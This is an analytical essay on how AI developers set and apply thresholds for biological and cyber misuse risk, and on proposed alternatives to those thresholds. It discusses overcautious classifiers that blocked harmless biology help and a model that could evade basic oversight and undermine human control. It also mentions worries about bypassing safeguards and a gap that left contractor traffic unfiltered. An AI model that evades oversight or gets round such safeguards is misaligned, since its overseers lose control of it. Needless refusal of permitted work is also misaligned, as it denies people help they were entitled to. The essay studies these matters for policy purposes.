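The best-documented example of the downside of acting early is the launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Anthropic said at the time that its safeguards were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests. Anthropic used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check what people ask and what the model answers. When a classifier detected biology, a less capable model took over the conversation and answered in place of the model the user had chosen.

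For the August update, Anthropic retrained the classifier on rules that exempt harmless uses in more detail, which cut these switches to the weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could then handle most questions about laboratory results, symptoms and biology lessons, and could give doctors and nurses more support. If the new rules are right, the switches they eliminated were unnecessary.

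Anthropic acknowledges that the remaining restrictions, which also cover molecular design, make Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research or drug development. This is difficult to avoid because good and bad uses can look the same. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the pathogen that the vaccine protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic has since opened a verification program that gives life scientists access to its models with looser safeguards.

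Anthropic defends the block by arguing that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months, including from programmers and others who never ask about biology. That is a good reason to have launched with a crude filter, but a weaker reason for restrictions that remain after the filter has improved, which need their own justification. The announcement gives no figures for how many people lost useful help or how many dangerous requests the filter caught, so outsiders can't compare the two.

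Anthropic had judged the model to be below CB-2, so this decision was not required by any comparison with COVID-19. The company had also never blocked biology so broadly on the earlier models that it treated as meeting CB-1, so it chose stricter protection than either threshold required.

### What happens when companies act below the line

Acting early in this way makes a late threshold less harmful. Even if CB-2 is set too high, a broad filter was already protecting the people it should have covered in June. OpenAI's early controls on Astra had a similar effect. A critic who looks only at the written definitions will therefore overestimate how late the companies act.

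But a company can remove a safeguard without breaking a promise if no threshold requires it. Leaving the decision to the company works well while it is cautious and under little commercial pressure. This is most likely to fail when a rival is ahead and customers are complaining, which is when a binding rule would help most. The LessWrong essay proposes warning levels below CB-2, partly so that companies would commit to these decisions before seeing a model's results.

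Without an agreed threshold for action, governments also have to improvise. SecureBio says officials worried that people could bypass Fable's safeguards and use its hacking abilities. The US Commerce Department reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals from the model, and the company shut it down worldwide. The department later lifted its restrictions but kept the right to restore them. SecureBio fears a similarly rushed response to biological risks, where officials would find it harder to tell how dangerous a model is.

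An early decision also protects people only if the safeguard works. For almost a year, Anthropic ran the conversations of roughly 50,000 contractors without its biology classifiers because the system had marked the traffic as internal. The August report disclosed about 133 million such exchanges. Mowshowitz thinks the company is right to worry mainly that similar mistakes exist elsewhere. A binding threshold wouldn't have prevented this mistake, since the company had already decided to use the classifiers.

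### Which errors come from the comparison itself?

The thresholds for hacking don't refer to any past attack, so they offer a rough check on whether comparison with disasters is the main source of trouble. If it were, these thresholds should have fewer problems, but Jackson and colleagues find that they don't. Many rest only on tests of ability or on narrow scenarios and have weak links to evidence, and companies typically don't base their thresholds on specific accounts of how an attack would happen. The thresholds for AI research don't refer to any disaster either, and Anthropic has repeatedly revised its own.

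| Error | Direction | Would it occur without a past event or year in the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| CB-2 leaves out novel weapons less harmful than COVID-19 | Late | Only if another high standard of severity replaced it |
| A fixed year credits AI with gains from cheaper equipment | Early | No |
| A familiar disaster sways an assessor's estimate | Either | Less likely, though other numbers could do the same |
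| One apparent weakness is enough for "not met" | Late | Yes |
| Companies change definitions when models come close | Late | Yes |
| Rivals' models raise the risk that companies accept | Late | Yes, and more easily |
| Test scores overstate practical help | Early | Yes |

Most of the errors in the table would therefore remain if developers deleted every reference to the past. The three that might disappear concern how severe a weapon has to be, which year counts as "before", and how people make estimates. The evidence for a bias differs between severity, actor and baseline.

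It is plausible, but has not been shown, that severity comparisons make developers act too late. The wording of CB-2 leaves a gap for weapons less deadly than COVID-19, and the high standard may help explain why Anthropic has no threshold for hacking. But no public verdict has yet depended on that gap. It would matter for a model that could replace a leading specialist, but only for a weapon that would kill hundreds of thousands of people. If Anthropic declared that such a model did not meet CB-2 and added no protections, the comparison with COVID-19 would have caused a delay.

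Assumptions about who the attacker is could plausibly make developers act too early or too late, and no study shows which error is larger. Thresholds for novices may come too early if AI helps novices less in practice than on paper. OpenAI's thresholds leave out experts working with known weapons, so they may come too late for that group. Neither error comes from the historical record. The people behind the best-known biological attacks and programs had scientific training, so a profile that followed the record more closely would pay more attention to experts.

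The choice of baseline affects whether developers act too early or too late, but nobody has measured by how much. A baseline fixed at an old year makes them act earlier as equipment improves, while comparison with rivals' models lets them act later as those models improve. To measure the difference, a company would have to judge the same model against both baselines and publish the two results in numbers. Anthropic comes closest, since its risk reports assess both the overall risk and the risk that its own models add. However, it describes the overall risk in words such as "low" and "very low", which Mowshowitz complains have no strict definition.

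## What could replace or supplement the comparison with past disasters?

Published proposals would set limits in four other ways: by stating an acceptable probability of harm, by estimating harm step by step, by adding warning levels below the existing thresholds, or by leaving a margin of safety. All four still use historical data, but mostly to estimate how often people attack, what attackers could do without AI, and what stops them, whereas a threshold such as CB-2 uses it to describe how bad a weapon would be.

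### A limit on the probability of harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) asks whether AI companies could use risk limits like those in aviation and nuclear power. In American aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must keep reducing the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth.

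For accidents that kill many people at once, regulators often draw a curve. It gives the highest acceptable yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people. The curve slopes downwards because larger disasters have to be rarer. A simple version is

F(N) = C/Nᵏ

where C sets how strict the limit is overall and k sets how much stricter it gets as the death toll rises. The table starts from 1 in 10,000 a year for 1,000 deaths, a level that Britain's Health and Safety Commission considers unacceptable for the transport of dangerous substances. The other rows are extrapolations.

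| Deaths | Limit if k = 1 | Limit if k = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1 in 10,000 a year |
| At least 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |
| At least 10 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 trillion |

When k is 1, a disaster ten times as large must be ten times as rare. When k is 2, it must be a hundred times as rare, which makes sense only if one very large disaster is worse than many small ones with the same total death toll.

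Regulators set very different limits on the acceptable probability of a disaster that kills 1,000 people, from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year, depending on the industry and country. Most seem to have copied their limits from someone else, and few have systematically weighed costs against benefits.

Anthropic's August estimates concerned a novel weapon at least ten times as damaging as COVID-19, which would mean about 150 million deaths. Under the British figure, with k = 1, the limit for such a disaster would be 1 in 1.5 billion a year. Anthropic's lowest estimate, 1 in 20,000 per decade (1 in 200,000 a year), is about 7,500 times as high. That estimate covers the whole danger, not just the part that Anthropic's models add, but the models would have to account for less than 1/7,500 of it to stay under the limit. The curve wasn't designed for disasters of this size, so the result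 may be as much a reason to doubt the extrapolation as to worry about AI.

#### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues don't think companies should base release decisions directly on risk limits, because estimates of AI risk are too unreliable. They suggest that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which ability would push the risk above that level, make that ability its capability threshold, and test for it as it does now. The risk limit would be one consideration among several in setting the threshold.

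Suppose a company accepts an added chance of 1 in 10,000 a year of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people, and expects one serious attempt every ten years. To stay within that limit, a model could raise an attempt's chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points. If 1% of attempts succeed without the model, a trial would need more than 100,000 people in each group to detect that increase. So a well-founded limit can produce a threshold that nobody can test. The calculation also depends on the expected number of attempts, which has to come from past attacks or a guess.

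The method still has advantages. A company that measures the risks from hacking and biology in the same unit can see whether it is guarding against one much more strictly than the other. If it sets the limit before it sees the results, it can't decide afterwards that the risk was acceptable. It could still skew its estimates to stay under the limit, so Koessler and colleagues suggest having different people estimate different steps of an attack.

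#### Is the lack of data a good excuse?

Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, argue that AI companies fall short of the basic standards of mature industries. The essay appears in a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) series but gives only their own views. They reviewed five safety frameworks from 2023 to early 2025. None stated how much risk the company would accept once its protections were in place, or provided for estimating probabilities. NASA, by contrast, often publishes its estimated chance of catastrophic failure and the level at which it would stop. In the petroleum industry, a documented risk needs either a plan to reduce it or a manager's explicit approval, and accident investigators look for risks that nobody had documented.

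The companies reply, through the Frontier Model Forum, that AI lacks the data and well-understood failures that aviation has. Collman and colleagues would still ask a company for a number, even a guess, because a very wide range would show the public how little the company knows.

They have the stronger argument on publishing estimates. Poor data are a good reason not to let an estimate determine whether a company releases a model, but they don't justify keeping the estimate private. Anthropic has since published ranges for several steps of an attack, which allowed Mowshowitz to identify the step whose range he thought was too low. But outsiders can't learn from the ranges alone what probability would make the company stop.

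### Estimating harm step by step

A capability threshold doesn't show how much harm a model is likely to cause or how much of it a safeguard would prevent. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to estimate this for hacking. Their project, led by the non-profit SaferAI, multiplies four factors:

expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

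In an invented example, 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $500,000 of damage per success, so the expected loss is $10 million a year. If AI increased all four factors by half, the loss would rise to about $51 million. Errors multiply in the same way, so if each factor were estimated at twice its true value, the estimated loss would be 16 times too high.

The researchers built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each, they first estimated the losses with little or no AI, using threat reports, past cases and expert review. They then estimated how each factor would change once a model could solve particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, each making about 50 estimates. To cover all nine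 scenarios, the researchers also had a language model play five different experts.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI models of autumn 2025 increased the expected losses, most of all for amateur phishing. In the other two, ransomware attacks on large companies and espionage by top state agencies, the estimated losses fell. According to the simulated experts, AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. Their ranges were also narrower than the baseline's, which removed some of the largest losses and lowered the average. The two decreases may therefore come partly from the method.

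The estimates were very uncertain. In the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was in places more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The two groups mostly agreed about the chance of success, but the simulated experts gave estimates up to 70% lower for quantities such as the number of attackers and the damage. The average of the human estimates was above the middle half of the range, so a few very large losses accounted for much of it. Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

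#### Updating one factor at a time

Like Jackson and colleagues, this project uses Bayesian networks, in which the probability of each factor depends on the factors that influence it. Suppose AI writes half of all phishing messages, and 12% of those messages fool someone, compared with 4% of the rest. Then 8% of all messages succeed. If a new survey shows that AI actually writes 90% of them, the estimate rises to 11.2%, and the other two figures can stay the same. Two experts who disagree about the total can also find out which factor they disagree about.

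Jackson and colleagues apply the method to phishing, where AI affects how convincing messages are, how well attackers choose and research their targets, how much of the work they can automate, and how well defenses respond. They offer a way to develop thresholds rather than a particular threshold.

The main weakness of such models is the historical data they start from. Attackers publish little, and mostly about their successes, while companies often hide attacks to protect their reputations. The data also go out of date quickly. Jackson and colleagues note that in early 2025 a criminal still directed much of his AI-assisted extortion himself, but by November a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign. Biological attacks would be even harder to model, because there have been too few to provide much data for estimating any of the four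 factors.

### Warning levels below the main threshold

In an April 2026 update to *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), Google DeepMind said it was adding Tracked Capability Levels to spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". A model reaches the level for weapons if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks that could cause "significant but not severe harm". Google must then judge whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable before it releases the model to the public. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, but only if the model reaches the higher, Critical level.

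The other tracked level concerns the model's own behavior. A model reaches it if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model significantly undermining human control. Hacking has no tracked level, although extorting many small companies is an obvious example of significant but not severe harm.

The new level for weapons differs from the Critical level only in severity. Both use the same kind of actor, the same "reference scenarios" and the same comparison with a world without generative AI. The framework doesn't specify how many deaths count as significant or severe, so a reader can't tell whether helping with an attack like the one on the Tokyo subway would reach the lower level, the higher one or neither.

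A proposal from June 2026 would instead base warning levels on the obstacles a model removes. Anthropic would keep CB-1 and CB-2 and add levels between them, each based on something the company can measure, such as how much faster a team finishes its work or how often people have to correct the model. The levels could treat gaps in knowledge separately from practical obstacles. Partial evidence would then count towards stronger protection, and the company would have to justify any decision not to strengthen it.

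In Anthropic's November exercise, for example, the graders' estimates imply that Opus 5.5 made the teams about four times as fast and Mythos 5.2 more than seven times as fast, assuming the teams had 16 hours with each model. A warning level set at a fivefold speedup would have applied to Mythos 5.2 but not to Opus 5.5, even though Anthropic judged both to be below CB-2.

The proposal leaves the levels to people with more expertise, but they can't use past disasters to decide between three times and ten. They would also have to decide which obstacles matter, and the best public evidence on this is the history of failed programs such as Aum Shinrikyo's. The proposal therefore drops the death toll but relies more heavily on the record of what went wrong in those programs.

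### A margin of safety

Another approach is to set the limit lower to allow for the possibility that any estimate may be wrong. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, University of California, Berkeley, 2025) recommends setting limits at a "substantial" level of risk instead of a "severe" one, with the aim of making them "good, not perfect". A company can't withdraw a model after letting anyone download it, so for models planned for such release, the paper suggests a limit well below the level of a human expert, for example halfway.

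For weapons, they set the limit at a model that is substantially more useful than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals. They share the worry that risk will creep up when companies compare new models only with existing ones. They also include harms that build up without a single disaster, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses, which the single-incident rule in California's law would not cover.

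A company can also apply the margin to statistics by requiring the top of the uncertainty range for uplift, rather than just the best estimate, to be below the limit. In the laboratory trial with novices, the best estimate was well below a doubling of the success rate, but the top of the range was above it. If the limit had been a doubling, the company couldn't have cleared the models under this stricter rule. Raman and colleagues say that a larger study is needed when the uncertainty range includes the limit.

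Their limits are hard to apply because they define "substantial" only as "something greater than detectable". The halfway point to expert performance also differs from test to test. On the virology questions that Anthropic uses, it would be about 0.11, roughly a fifth of Mythos 5.1's score. OpenAI's o3 matched virologists two months after the recommendations came out, yet that summer's trial showed no clear benefit to novices. A margin measured in test scores would have given a very early warning, perhaps too early to be useful. Such a margin allows for measurement errors but doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

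Raman and colleagues don't want every crossed limit to stop a model, since some could require only more precautions. They also think companies shouldn't set the limits alone, because a company and the public may differ about how much risk is worth taking.

### Do companies say how much risk they accept?

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve published frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100%. Two researchers gave the first scores, and two others checked them for consistency. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. A framework that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

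The scores for defining a risk tolerance, the most risk a company will accept, were even lower. The table compares them with the July 2025 scores in the Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), which used closely matching criteria.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | 57% | 13% |
| Meta | 24% | 22% |
| OpenAI | 16% | 16% |
| Anthropic | 7% | Below 10% |
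| Google DeepMind | 3% | Below 10% |

No company specified both a size of harm and a probability. OpenAI got little credit for setting a minimum of thousands of deaths because it doesn't say how likely such harm may be. xAI's policy mentions more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, but sets no limit for losing control of a model. xAI replaced its draft policy with a final version in August 2025, which may explain part of the fall in its rating, though the criteria also changed slightly.

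SaferAI took its criteria largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so the low scores partly reflect the choice of standard. It also helped write G42's framework, which came third. The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is, so a company could score well with a recklessly high limit. The assessment covered version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and doesn't apply to the rewritten one.

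The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a newer rating from July that looks at safety practices more broadly, ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because it runs a wider range of tests and works with outside testers. Anthropic had the best overall grade, a C+, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index's reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause near danger thresholds. Stelling and colleagues argue that an explicit risk tolerance would make it easier to notice when a company lowers its standards. If a company changed its limit from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, everyone could see that the limit was a hundred times looser. It is much harder to tell whether a standard has loosened when a company rewords "significantly help".

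### What each proposal still takes from the past

| Proposal | What it changes | What it still needs from history |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical risk limits | States an acceptable probability for each size of harm | How often people attempt attacks, and how often they succeed |
| Step-by-step models | Estimate the harm instead of naming a disaster | Attacks and losses from before AI |
| Tracked Capability Levels | Lower the required severity | Past misuse, when Google judges its safeguards |
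| Levels based on obstacles | Measure what a model makes easier | Why earlier weapons programs failed |
| Berkeley margin of safety | Sets the limit before the harm is severe | What people can do with older sources of information |

The levels based on obstacles and the Berkeley limit for weapons could work without an estimate of how many people a weapon would kill. The numerical limits and step-by-step models need such estimates for every size of attack, which is more than a comparison with COVID-19 requires.

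Records of attacks that failed or did little damage would often be the most useful, because they show how many people try and what stops them. Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. AI companies can help because they see dangerous requests from people who never attack anyone. Pooling their counts of these requests would give a first estimate of the number of attempts, but it would miss anyone who runs a model privately and include many people who are only curious.
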